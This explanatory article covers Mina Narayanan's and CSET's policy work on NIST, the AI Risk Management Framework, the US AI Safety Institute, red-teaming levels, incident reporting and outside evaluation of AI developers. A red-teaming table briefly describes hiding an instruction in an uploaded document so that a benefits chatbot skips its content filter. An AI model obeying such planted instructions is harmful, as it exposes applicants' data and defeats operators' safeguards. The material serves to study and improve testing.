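# Mina Narayanan on NIST and the US AI Safety Institute

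## NIST, the AI Safety Institute and Narayanan's public record

Mina Narayanan is a senior research analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organization within Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service. She studies how the United States governs artificial intelligence. Much of her work concerns the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the AI safety institute that the Commerce Department set up inside it in November 2023.

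### What NIST does

NIST is the Commerce Department's agency for measurement science and technical standards. Elham Tabassi (2024), then the agency's chief AI advisor, described its mission in *AI Innovation Lab* as promoting American innovation and industrial competitiveness. Measurement science is the study of how to measure a property so that the result is valid and others can repeat it. This problem is mostly solved for length and voltage, but it is newer and still open for chatbot safety, and much of NIST's work on AI consists of working out what a sensible measurement would be.

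NIST publishes methods and guidance that companies can adopt if they find them useful. Unlike a regulator, it cannot order AI developers to do something or penalize them for refusing. When a bank uses AI to decide on loans, or an employer uses it to choose among applicants, the agencies that already police lending and hiring have authority over the decision. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, made this distinction in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. She said her institute was not a regulator partly because it worked on the most advanced models, a field so new and changeable that the institute had to stay nimble.

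There is also a legal reason for keeping the guidance voluntary. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NIST to produce a resource for managing AI risk, and the agency wrote one for organizations of any size in any sector. Guidance that broad would work poorly as binding rules, but because it is voluntary, a careless company can ignore it.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

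NIST released the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) on January 26, 2023, after 18 months of work and about 400 sets of formal comments on its drafts from more than 240 organizations. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the framework is meant to help organizations that design, develop, deploy or use AI manage its risks. NIST argued that ordinary software standards are not enough, partly because the data behind an AI system can shift over time and change its behavior in ways that are hard to understand, and partly because the harm often depends on who operates the system and where.

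The framework's working part, its Core, has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides them into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each describing an outcome.

Govern covers the policies, roles and accountability of the whole organization. The hospital might keep an inventory of every AI system it runs, so that none is forgotten until it fails. Map covers context. The hospital records what the software is for, who will read its output and what its limits are, such as having been trained only on adults. Managers should then know enough to decide whether to go ahead at all. For Measure, the hospital tests the software on scans from its own machines and patients, because NIST wants evidence from conditions close to those of actual use. Manage covers acting on the test results. Here the hospital would give a named person the responsibility and the means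 to switch the system off if it stops performing as intended.

NIST says the Core is not a checklist and its actions need not follow a fixed order, although it expects most users to put governance in place first and then turn to mapping. An organization may also choose only some of the categories.

The framework's weak point is how much it leaves open. Under the measure function, an organization should demonstrate that a system is safe and that the remaining risk stays within its risk tolerance. But the organization sets that tolerance itself, and the Core contains no test or threshold for it. Two hospitals could follow the framework in good faith and accept very different error rates, so a patient who heard that both "use the AI RMF" would learn little about either. To address this, NIST encouraged organizations to write and share profiles, which apply the framework to one setting, and CSET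 later published a template for them.

### Executive Order 14110 and the new institute

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The order gave NIST many tasks, most due within 270 days. NIST had to write guidelines for red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. It also had to start an initiative on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and work with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation to help make testbeds available. Biden also told NIST to work with industry on screening orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, which someone could use to build a pathogen.

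The table lists the main written products with their due dates, which come from Tabassi's slides. The last column draws on Kelly's interview and a one-page NIST summary (2024).

| Task | Due | Status by September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Companion to the AI RMF for generative AI | July 26, 2024 | Final; describes 12 risks |
| Companion to NIST's secure software framework | July 26, 2024 | Final |
| Plan for international work on AI standards | July 26, 2024 | Final |
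| Guidelines for testing and managing the most capable models | July 26, 2024 | First draft, on deliberate misuse |
| Report on labeling and detecting AI-generated content | June 26, 2024 | Memo sent to the White House; detailed report in preparation |
| Guidelines on differential privacy, a way to share facts about a group while limiting what leaks about any one person | October 29, 2024 | First draft |

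Kelly said at the end of July that the government had not missed a single deadline under the order. For NIST, that is fair only if a draft counts as meeting a deadline. The misuse guidance had just opened for 45 days of public comment, and NIST still described its guidelines for evaluation and red-teaming as under development, though it had published a lot in nine months.

Other parts of the order made it possible for NIST's voluntary guidance to become legally binding. Biden told the Department of Homeland Security to work the AI RMF into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Senior White House officials were then to coordinate steps by agencies to make all or parts of those guidelines mandatory. He also had the Commerce Secretary require companies building certain very large models to report their red-team results, using NIST's guidance once it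 existed. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the main threshold was a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The legal authority for this reporting requirement came from the Defense Production Act, a national defense law. NIST gained no enforcement power, but its wording now mattered more because its definition of a proper red-team test could affect what companies had to report.

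The order gave these jobs to the Commerce Secretary and NIST's director. The department announced the safety institute separately from the order, on November 1, 2023, during the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom. According to the Commerce Department's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models." Its listed tasks were similar to NIST's traditional work: helping develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, developing standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and providing places where researchers could test for emerging risks. A day later, NIST (2023) called for members of a consortium to support the institute. By mid-2024 the consortium had more than 280 members, including frontier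 laboratories, universities and civil society groups.

Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, chose Kelly as director. Kelly came from the White House National Economic Council, where she had helped drive the executive order. Her head of safety was Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. Kelly described the institute's mission as advancing the science of AI safety, and she divided its work into testing, guidance and research. In her slides from June 2024, published with Tabassi's, she put testing first. She described a new government capability to test frontier models directly, focusing initially on abilities that could threaten national security, and to give the developers feedback.

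NIST would now test particular companies' products as well as write standards and advise on how to test, and some people thought this was a mistake. In August 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an excerpt from a Tech Policy Press piece in which a CNAS expert argued that NIST had succeeded by staying neutral and keeping to measurement science (CNAS, 2024). The expert said that having NIST conduct evaluations put its neutrality at risk, and that an "increasingly politicized" safety institute added to the risk.

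Three weeks earlier, Kelly had argued that testing, research and guidance should inform each other, and that the government could draw on expertise about cyberattacks and biological threats from its defense, intelligence and health agencies. Her case looks stronger for those national security risks, where some of the relevant knowledge is secret, than for AI risks in general. But the concern about neutrality remains, because a company that dislikes its result has a reason to attack the tester, and NIST had long depended on companies' willing cooperation.

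At the order's first anniversary, in autumn 2024, the Commerce Department could report that it had established and staffed the institute. Developments in the institute's budget, name and direction came in later years.

### Whose views the record holds

According to CSET, Narayanan has a bachelor's degree in software engineering from Auburn University, with a minor in political science, and a master's in public policy and management from Carnegie Mellon University. At the National Institute of Nursing Research, she analyzed research portfolios using topic modeling, a statistical method for sorting large numbers of texts by subject. She then monitored international child abduction cases at the State Department. At CSET she studies AI standards, risk management practices and evaluations (structured tests of what a system can do or what risk it poses), a set of subjects close to NIST's own agenda.

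Narayanan's own views are harder to identify than her list of publications suggests, because she shares credit for most of the work with co-authors or her employer.

Narayanan usually writes her reports with others. She is the first author of *Repurposing the Wheel* (2023), a workshop report on what AI could learn from standards in other fields, written with Alexandra Seymour, Heather Frase and Karson Elmgren. All four presumably accepted its recommendations, but outsiders cannot tell who proposed or initially opposed each one, and some ideas may have come from workshop participants. The recommendations should therefore be credited to Narayanan and her co-authors. The same applies to her joint op-eds, such as one in *The Hill* with Jessica Ji and Vikram Venkatram and one in *Newsweek* with Matthias Oschinski.

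CSET's submissions to the government are weaker evidence of her opinions, because CSET responds as an institution when an agency publishes a request for information (RFI), a public call for written advice. NIST issued an RFI in December 2023 to prepare for its work under the executive order, and CSET (2024) replied on February 2. The reply lists Narayanan at the top as the primary point of contact, but she may have written all of it or only compiled it. It is written on behalf of CSET throughout, and CSET attributes it to two of its teams, Assessment and CyberAI.

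The submission links each block of advice to the research behind it, so the advice can be attributed more precisely. The proposals on accreditation (formal recognition that an outside body is competent to check whether a standard has been met) and on testbeds for voluntary standards refer back to *Repurposing the Wheel*, which Narayanan co-wrote. The red-teaming advice comes from a separate CSET explainer, and the definition of AI harm comes from CSET's harm framework. One set of criteria, for judging how severe an error is, originated outside CSET, with the Special Competitive Studies Project and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. It is therefore defensible to attribute the accreditation and testbed proposals to "Narayanan and her co-authors", but the rest is CSET's position and it would be wrong to present it as Narayanan's own argument.

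In September 2022, CSET commented on the second draft of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. *Comment to NIST on the AI Risk Management Framework* has no named author, although Narayanan's staff page lists it among related content. CSET complained that the draft ignored the environmental risks of AI, such as the energy that large-scale development consumes, and asked NIST to mention environmental assessment in the Core. The final Core does so. CSET also objected to the way NIST had coupled some characteristics of trustworthy AI, which it thought would confuse engineers, but the final framework still has pairs such as "secure and resilient" and "explainable and interpretable." NIST received hundreds of other comments, so CSET's request may not be why the final Core mentions environmental assessment, and nothing in the comment ties either request to Narayanan personally.

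Narayanan speaks most directly for herself in press and podcast remarks. She has commented in TechCrunch on the lack of transparency in how the government evaluates advanced models before release, and in Defense One on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. She has also discussed assessing AI systems on the consulting firm Corner Alliance's podcast. When a journalist quotes her, the view is hers, but a paraphrase is less reliable because the journalist chose the words. Short quotations also leave out qualifications that a thirty-page report has room for, and in them she is answering someone else's question. A podcast gives her more time to explain herself. The best evidence of her views is agreement between different kinds of source. If she says in an interview what she and her colleagues had already argued in a report, there is little doubt that she holds the view.

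## Making NIST's voluntary guidance usable

CSET commented on both drafts of the AI RMF in 2022. By the second draft, NIST had made several of the changes CSET wanted, such as explaining who the framework was for and putting the govern function first. But CSET (2022) complained that NIST's companion Playbook of suggested actions was not actionable enough. One entry's suggested action was to define the task the AI system would support, which only restated the outcome it should have helped readers reach. Many documentation questions asked whether an organization had done something without explaining how to do it.

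To make the Playbook more practical, CSET suggested that NIST recommend a unit for measuring a project's computation, such as floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and a method for counting them. Different divisions of a company could then report comparable figures. CSET named Narayanan as the contact but credited the computation and environmental suggestions to work with Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Andrew Critch of UC Berkeley.

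Politics has since complicated the environmental request. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to climate change, misinformation, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. NIST says on its website that the revision is in progress. Whether the Core keeps its mention of environmental assessment may depend on how broadly NIST reads that instruction.

### Choosing among frameworks

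An organization that wants to use AI responsibly can choose from dozens of frameworks, but many do not specify who should use them. In *A Matrix for Selecting Responsible AI Frameworks*, Narayanan and Schoeberl (2023) sorted about 40 frameworks by user and by focus. The users are either development and production teams, such as engineers and data scientists, or governance teams, such as executives and board members. Frameworks can focus on a system's components, the stages of its life cycle, or characteristics such as privacy, and some cover more than one of these.

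A data scientist who needs to document training data would look under development teams, components and life stages, and find *Datasheets for Datasets*. The AI RMF is under governance teams and life stages, although its four functions do not each belong to a particular stage. Engineers at a company that adopts it may therefore want something closer to their work, such as model cards, which are short documents on what a model is for and how well it performs.

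The matrix shortens the search but doesn't indicate whether a framework works. It also omits formal standards, partly because many are behind paywalls. The paper is the clearest evidence of Narayanan's own views on applying the AI RMF, since she is one of its two named authors. Narayanan (2023) summarized it under her name alone for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

### A template for profiles

NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023) explains that the agency prescribed no template for profiles so that users would have flexibility. CSET published a template in mid-2023, in *Translating AI Risk Management Into Practice*. CSET credits it to its AI Assessment team, where Narayanan worked, and names no individual author. The team consulted people in government, research and nonprofits, and CSET borrowed parts of the layout from cybersecurity profiles and a Pentagon guide to test planning.

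In CSET's *NIST AI RMF Profile Template*, an organization first decides whether it is describing its current practice or a target. It then lists the people with a stake in the system, including those who never use it but feel its effects, and names who can sign off on tasks and who can accept a risk. For each stage of the system's life, it records:

- the decision points, and who is accountable at each;
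- the entrance criteria for starting and the exit criteria for moving on;
- the outputs and documents that staff must produce;
- the resources they need, including skills, computing power, hardware and testing tools.

Here is how the hospital from the earlier example might fill in the evaluation stage for software that flags urgent scans. The hospital and all entries are invented.

| Part of the template | Illustrative entry |
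|---|---|
| AI RMF outcome | Measure performance in conditions similar to actual use, and document the results (Measure 2.3) |
| Stakeholders without decision authority | Radiologists who will see the flags; patients |
| Signs off on testing | Head of radiology |
| Can accept the remaining risk | Chief medical officer |
| Entrance criterion | 2,000 of the hospital's own scans, each with two radiologists' readings, by March 1 |
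| Resources | One data analyst and two radiologists for three weeks; a secure server; testing software |
| Exit criterion | The software flags at least 95% of urgent scans |
| Outputs | Test report by March 22; signed decision by March 29 |

Suppose the software flags only 93% of urgent scans. Under the AI RMF alone, the hospital would know to measure performance, but it might not have decided who must act on a disappointing result. With this profile, the head of radiology cannot pass the software. The chief medical officer has until March 29 to send it back or accept in writing that it will miss about seven urgent scans in a hundred. If the software later misses a stroke, the hospital can find out who approved it and what they knew.

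CSET also suggests ranking the framework's subcategories for each reader. Its example for a system operator gives high priority to monitoring the system in use, medium priority to testing before deployment, and low priority to rules for evaluations with human subjects.

The template doesn't help the hospital decide whether 95% is good enough, so a careless organization could complete it and still set a poor threshold. It also suits large organizations better, since in a company of five the same person might run the tests, sign off on them and accept the risk.

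CSET repeated the template's documentation list in its 2024 submission to NIST, arguing that clear roles and timelines would help organizations prioritize the framework's actions. In April 2026, three other CSET researchers wrote in *Operationalizing AI Guidance* that organizations were still struggling to integrate AI and that useful research was easily lost among so many efforts (Crichton, Reddy and Ji 2026).

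### What five industries taught

*Repurposing the Wheel* draws on five workshop sessions that CSET and CNAS held jointly between July and October 2022. Speakers presented case studies to a selected group from universities, companies, nonprofits and governments, most of whom had experience with AI. In the last session, the participants discussed common themes, from which the authors drew six findings and 11 recommendations. The workshops were a good way to collect ideas, but they could not show that what worked in one industry would work for AI.

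The most useful warning came from finance. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, lets the most important banks choose the size of their buffer against failure from a permitted range. A presenter said that banks typically choose the riskiest value allowed because it is the most profitable. Narayanan and colleagues concluded that standard-setters should expect most companies to choose one end of any range they are given. This is a problem for the AI RMF, which doesn't set even a range for risk tolerance.

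The lesson from worker safety was to separate help from enforcement. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) supports free consultations for smaller businesses, and the consultants do not report violations to its enforcement staff. But OSHA wrote rules slowly, averaging more than seven years per standard between 1981 and 2010.

NIST's voluntary cybersecurity framework of 2014 began as guidance for critical infrastructure and later became a basis for much broader standards. This is encouraging for the AI RMF, but a widely adopted standard may still not be effective. In the case study on sustainable buildings, developers widely adopted LEED, a private green-building standard, because it improved their reputation and saved money. Yet some researchers found that its link to environmental outcomes was weaker than people had thought.

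Medical devices show how safety testing can become outdated. The Food and Drug Administration can approve a device faster if it is substantially equivalent to an earlier one. After many small changes, each harmless by itself, the latest device may be very different from the one originally tested. The problem is worse for AI because developers often update models, and a system can behave differently in a new setting even if nobody changes it.

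The 11 recommendations follow from these lessons.

| Finding | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Connections between systems can spread risk | Infrastructure operators should track them; White House guidance should make agencies identify them |
| Testing should match the risk and continue as systems change | The Defense Department should set AI-specific thresholds for stricter testing; agencies should establish and share rules for retesting |
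| Smaller businesses need help with compliance | Congress should create a pilot AI Compliance Assistance Office |
| Outside organizations can remove barriers | An independent body should study accreditation; professional organizations should create access funds, whistleblower protections and anonymous risk reporting |
| Governance does not always require regulation | The G7 should discuss an AI version of the Financial Action Task Force; NIST should create a portal for technical developments |
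| Standards need coordination and regular checks | Standards bodies should meet twice a year; NIST should support testbeds for standards |

CSET included the last six recommendations in its 2024 submission and left out the first five, perhaps because NIST could do little about them.

### Keeping guidance up to date

Narayanan and colleagues proposed the portal because NIST took four years to update its cybersecurity framework, which they considered too slow for AI. They wanted companies to post developments on an existing NIST website as they happened, such as a large increase in AI capabilities or a fall in the resources needed to achieve them. NIST would check the quality of submissions, and people could try out wording there before the next formal revision.

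Companies would have weak incentives to take part. A developer might not want to tell competitors about an advance, or might be too eager to announce one that makes its product look good. NIST would need enough experts to tell the difference quickly.

NIST has instead tried to speed up the writing of standards. In its "Zero Drafts" pilot, staff choose a topic, collect public comments on an outline, write a full draft and submit it to a standards organization. By March 2026 NIST had released outlines on two topics, testing AI systems and documenting datasets and models, but NIST (2026) still listed full drafts as a next step. Like the portal, the pilot aims to prepare text early and with wider participation, but it doesn't give companies a place to report advances as they occur. In March 2026 the AI RMF was more than three years old and awaiting its first revision, although NIST had added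 the generative AI companion in 2024.

The twice-yearly summits addressed the risk that several regulators could impose conflicting requirements on the same general-purpose AI system. Standards bodies would meet to align their review processes and discuss whether their standards worked. But Narayanan and colleagues acknowledged that coordinating more people can slow the work, and a meeting cannot make independent bodies agree.

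Parts of this idea have appeared in other forms. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan called for meetings at least twice a year, though these were about how to build AI evaluations. NIST linked this task to a series of public webinars, the first of which drew more than 1,700 registrations. Schlenoff, speaking for NIST in a keynote, described a working group that NIST founded and co-chairs to coordinate federal agencies on AI standards. NIST has also published "crosswalks," which match parts of the AI RMF to other frameworks and standards. These may help a company avoid doing the same work twice, but they can't remove a real conflict between two requirements.

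### Getting companies to follow standards

A single standard can cost hundreds of dollars, and a business may need several. Some federal regulations incorporate private standards that people must buy or travel to Washington to read. Narayanan and colleagues proposed that professional organizations create funds to help small and medium-sized businesses get access to standards. They pointed to the American Society of Safety Professionals, whose $180 annual membership includes access to industry standards.

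Buying a standard usually costs less than complying with it. The paper cited a European estimate that a small business could spend a couple of hundred thousand euros on a quality management system for one high-risk AI product. An access fund would barely reduce that cost. The paper's proposed compliance office could have helped more, but it is one of the five recommendations that CSET left out in 2024. NIST's public Zero Drafts let small businesses read and comment on early text for free, but the finished standard may not be free.

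The most ambitious proposal was an AI equivalent of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Three times a year, FATF publishes a grey list of countries under increased monitoring and a black list of high-risk countries. Its members scrutinize dealings with blacklisted countries more closely and sometimes take countermeasures. Narayanan and colleagues cited figures showing that 72 of 98 listed countries had improved their systems and come off the lists.

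Their AI version could list both countries and companies. The grey list would cover those whose conduct was questionable, and the black list would cover those with a record of unsafe behavior who resisted change. The lists were meant to give governments and developers a reason to improve before anyone passed binding rules.

The comparison is doubtful. FATF judges countries against agreed standards, and its members can make banking harder for those that fail. An AI body would first have to define "questionable conduct" and then persuade governments to list their own leading companies. If being listed had no other consequences, a company might accept some bad publicity. The figure of 72 countries also does not show how many would have improved without the lists.

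US policy has since changed direction. According to NIST's March 2026 webinar *The International AI Standards Landscape*, the Action Plan directed officials to advocate for international approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. NIST's AI center also publishes evaluations of Chinese models. These can publicly embarrass a developer, but they are one government's judgments of a rival's products, whereas FATF's members apply shared rules.

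### Checking compliance and results

A company that can choose who certifies its AI system may choose the most lenient certifier. Accreditation, which scrutinizes the certifiers themselves, can make that harder. Narayanan and colleagues wanted the White House budget office to commission a study of how accreditation should work for AI from a body with no role in certification, such as a federally funded research center. Existing accreditation bodies would accredit AI certifiers by default, with engineering and computing associations as an alternative.

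The case for accreditation is good, but it may be too early to introduce it. Two certifiers can follow the same procedure consistently and still miss a dangerous flaw if nobody knows how to test for it, and an official seal would then give customers false confidence. In its March 2026 webinar, NIST listed conformity assessment (checking that something meets a standard) and datasets for testing among the topics that need more scientific work before standardization. This supports the proposal to study accreditation before introducing it.

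NIST is nevertheless contributing to ISO/IEC 42007, an international standards project on conformity assessment schemes for AI. Of the work in NIST's 2026 plans, this project is the closest match to the accreditation proposal. The plans do not mention the independent study.

Even an honest certificate would show only that a company had followed a standard, and the standard might not reduce harm. The testbeds were meant to address this problem. Congress had already authorized NIST to create AI testbeds in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Narayanan and colleagues wanted NIST to adapt them for voluntary standards, using regulatory sandboxes as a model, where companies try products under a regulator's supervision. Experts would help developers find out whether their systems met a standard. NIST would learn where companies had difficulty, whether advances in technology had made the standard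 outdated, and whether new metrics from outside groups were worth adopting.

This would be a good way to find standards that are vague or impossible to follow. It would be less informative about effects in the world, because a system can pass in a controlled setting and cause harm elsewhere. The companies that volunteer may also be more careful than the rest. As a first step, the authors suggested simple measures such as comparing how often organizations suffer cybersecurity incidents. But an organization that adopts a standard may have fewer incidents because it was already well run. Comparing each organization's incidents before and after adoption would help, but only if it had kept good records beforehand.

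In July 2026 NIST launched a platform called AI Technology Evaluation. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported that it would provide exclusive data for grading models' performance in selected areas. Like the proposed testbed, the platform gives developers a common place to test, but it grades models, while under the testbed proposal NIST would also examine the standards. The Action Plan's work with particular industries comes closer to measuring results, since NIST must help speed up national AI standards and measure how much AI raises productivity. But productivity is not safety, and NIST listed no project in March 2026 to measure whether organizations that follow AI standards cause less harm.

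## What AI testing should measure

To find out whether a standard reduces harm, NIST would need a definition of harm and tests that can detect it. CSET advised NIST on both in its submission of February 2, 2024, which did not mention the three-month-old AI Safety Institute. A year later Narayanan co-wrote a report on how researchers test AI explanations, with recommendations for policymakers in general. Neither document addresses its advice to the institute by name, although Kelly put testing first among the institute's tasks.

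### Testing more than prompts

Much AI red-teaming consists of typing prompts into a chatbot to see whether it produces something harmful. CSET told NIST that this was too narrow. Cybersecurity red teams also attack applications and whole systems, and CSET wanted AI red teams to work at four levels. The table applies these levels to an invented chatbot that answers questions about government benefits and can look up applicants' files.

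| Level | What a red team might try |
|---|---|
| Model | Ask the underlying model for false or discriminatory answers, without the agency's software around it |
| System | Hide an instruction in an uploaded document that makes the chatbot skip its content filter |
| User's interaction with the system | See whether a worried applicant comes to trust a wrong answer about a deadline |
| Deployment | Try to get one applicant's file while logged in as another, on the agency's real network |

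The chatbot could pass the first test and fail the last, because a model tested in isolation has no access to personal files and so can't leak them. CSET said people had a poor understanding of the risks of embedding a foundation model (a general-purpose model that other products build on) in a larger system and giving it privileges. It wanted red teams to prioritize weaknesses in systems and deployments, especially for possible government uses.

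This is good advice, but expensive to follow. A developer can test a model once for all its customers, whereas the deployment at each hospital or benefits agency would need its own test. CSET did not say how developers and customers should divide the work.

CSET also wanted testers to be chosen to suit the risk. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, it suggested including specialists, who could help show whether a model is dangerous only when experts use it. If a model gives useful help with a weapon to a trained chemist but not to a novice, far fewer people could misuse it. Some of the necessary knowledge is classified, particularly on nuclear security, so a private testing firm may not be able to run these tests alone.

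CSET wanted members of the affected communities to help test for discriminatory output. It acknowledged that this could take a lot of labor, since some participants would first have to learn what the models can and can't do. It also asked testers to secure their logs of prompts and responses, since a record of successful attacks would help future attackers.

### Who should do the testing

CSET described three ways to organize red-teaming:

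- The developer's employees design, direct and carry out the tests.
- The developer's employees design and direct the tests, perhaps with outside advice, and outside experts carry them out.
- An independent organization designs, directs, carries out and oversees the tests, and the developer only provides access.

CSET wanted foundation models, frontier models and safety-critical systems to be tested by the company's employees, by outside experts under the company's direction, and by an independent organization. It did not explain why, but each arrangement has an advantage that the others lack. Employees know the system best and can test it early, while changes are still easy to make. Outside experts may know things about pathogens or power grids that nobody at the company does, although the company still decides what they look for. An independent organization can look for problems that the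 company would prefer not to find, but it may understand the system less well and needs a lot of access.

*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) described outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence for them. In 2026 two leading developers gave outside evaluators extensive access, on different terms. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June of that year. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of the model and access to its raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post.

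The terms Anthropic announced in October were less restrictive. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the company could not veto the team's conclusions. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

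An early result shows how redaction can limit outside scrutiny. On November 5 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see roughly what is missing. But METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't check which one is best.

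Some critics do not accept METR as independent. A month before Anthropic announced its terms, SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's promise not to veto reports answers part of this criticism, but not the point about authority, because a company that grants access voluntarily can usually withdraw it.

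Anthropic's arrangement does not quite meet CSET's definition of independent testing, since a developer that edits the results does more than provide access. METR's November study was also a broad assessment of the company, not a red-team exercise. But CSET's advice has a gap here too, because it covered who designs and runs a test but not who controls publication. Both OpenAI and Anthropic kept some of that control in 2026. Some redaction is easy to defend, such as removing instructions for making a pathogen. It is harder to judge when the evidence might help competitors, because the company then has a commercial reason to withhold it as well as a possible safety reason.

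### What counts as harm

A red team also needs to know what it is looking for. CSET's definition of AI harm has four parts: an affected entity, harm or potential harm to that entity, the behavior of an AI system, and a direct link between the two.

Suppose the hospital's software fails to flag a scan that shows a stroke, and the patient gets treatment hours late. All four parts of the definition are present. If the software flags the scan but the radiologist overlooks the flag, the patient suffers the same injury, but the direct link is doubtful. The radiologist might reply that the software had raised fifty false alarms that morning. Many real disputes would probably be about the direct link.

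CSET counted potential harm separately from harm that had occurred. If a nurse noticed the missed stroke in time, the hospital would still record the error but wouldn't count the patient as injured. CSET's categories of harm include physical injury, financial loss, property damage, biased treatment and violations of privacy or democratic norms, and one event can involve several.

CSET also listed three ways harm can occur: an AI system can cause harm unintentionally, it can cause harm intentionally, or people and other AI systems can harm it. The third doesn't fit the definition well, because when a person sabotages a model, the damage comes from the person's behavior rather than the AI system's.

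### Reporting incidents

CSET thought the United States would probably need several kinds of incident reporting, because each has weaknesses that the others can offset.

Mandatory reporting makes companies supply the same information each time, but it can create a lot of paperwork and adapts slowly to new kinds of incidents. Voluntary reporting is less burdensome and more flexible, although companies may leave out whatever embarrasses them. Citizen reporting, in which outsiders act as watchdogs, can start quickly and is likely to pick up new harms, but its reports are the least consistent. A patients' group might be the first to suspect that the hospital's software misses strokes more often in women, but it would take mandatory reports from many hospitals to establish how often.

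CSET wanted developers and deployers to trace all errors internally but report only the serious or novel ones. NIST would ideally give guidance on handling errors, and regulators and the federal government would define which events were serious. This division of responsibilities suits NIST, which has no power to demand reports.

CSET also wanted professional organizations to run anonymous reporting programs. Nobody should be able to trace a report to a particular company, so that companies would let their employees take part. The reports would help standards bodies learn about common problems, but a regulator could not use them to make a particular company fix its product.

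CSET returned to the subject in March 2024 with *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, and a follow-up report identified what mandatory incident reports should document.

### How serious is an error?

A duty to report serious errors depends on how regulators define "serious." CSET argued that regulators should consider how many people are exposed to an error as well as how badly it harms each person. Otherwise, a long-running error that does a little harm to a large population would usually not count as serious.

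In an invented example, one company's AI billing software wrongly takes a large sum from a few customers. Another company's software overcharges many customers by $3 a month for ten months.

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per customer | $20,000 | $30 |
| Customers affected | 5 | 400,000 |
| Total loss | $100,000 | $12 million |

If a regulator required reports only for losses above $1,000 per person, the second company would never have to report its error, even though its customers lost 120 times as much in total. A report after one month, when the error had cost them $1.2 million, could have prevented the other $10.8 million in losses.

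The total isn't enough by itself either, because someone who loses $20,000 could lose their home, while most people would hardly notice losing $30. CSET wanted assessors to consider both intensity and exposure, but it gave no formula for combining them. It pointed to four factors taken from the Special Competitive Studies Project and Johns Hopkins: scale, scope, disproportionality and duration. Duration would matter for the second company because it overcharged customers for ten months. Disproportionality would matter if most of those customers were, say, pensioners.

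CSET was still checking whether these factors worked for cases in the public AI Incident Database. Its preliminary results suggested that they did, but the range of values for each factor depended on the type of harm. CSET therefore cautioned that the severity of different kinds of harm is hard to compare. If a third company leaked the medical records of 10,000 people, a regulator could not tell from the example whether that was worse than a $12 million overcharge. The regulator could set a separate reporting threshold for each kind of harm, but would still have to decide how strict to make each one.

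### Does an explanation help anyone?

Narayanan discussed the challenges of assessing AI systems in a March 2024 podcast interview, *Assessing Risks and Setting Effective AI Standards*. The show notes list the need for standards and testing to address bias, along with funding and coordination between branches of government. She examined testing in more detail in *Putting Explainable AI to the Test*, which she wrote with Christian Schoeberl and Tim Rudner and which CSET published in February 2025.

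Policymakers often say that responsible AI should be explainable and interpretable, meaning roughly that people should be able to understand how it reaches its results and what they mean. To find out how researchers test whether AI systems have these qualities, Narayanan and her co-authors reviewed studies of recommendation systems, which suggest films, products or news and often give reasons such as "because you watched this." They used research papers because companies don't always publish data on their own evaluations, and because researchers' methods can guide what companies do.

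They found that researchers described the two concepts in different ways and did not clearly separate them. They also identified five kinds of evaluation. For a film service, these might work as follows:

- In a case study, researchers present a few explanations and discuss whether they look reasonable.
- In a comparative evaluation, they score the system against other methods.
- In parameter tuning, they change the system's settings and record the effect.
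- In a survey, they ask people what they think of the explanations.
- In an operational evaluation, they observe what happens when people use the system.

Case studies appeared in 88% of the papers and comparative evaluations in 63%, but surveys appeared in only 19% and operational evaluations in 4% (Werner, 2025, *Report Finds Gaps in AI Explainability Testing, Calls for Stronger Evaluation Standards*). The shares add up to more than 100% because researchers combined approaches, according to CSET's *Key Takeaways from "Putting Explainable AI to the Test"*.

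The main finding was that researchers strongly favored tests of correctness over tests of effectiveness. A test of correctness checks whether a system meets its designers' specification. For example, the specification might require the film service's explanation to name the film in a viewer's history that most influenced a recommendation. Researchers could remove each film from the history in turn and check whether removing the named film changes the recommendation most.

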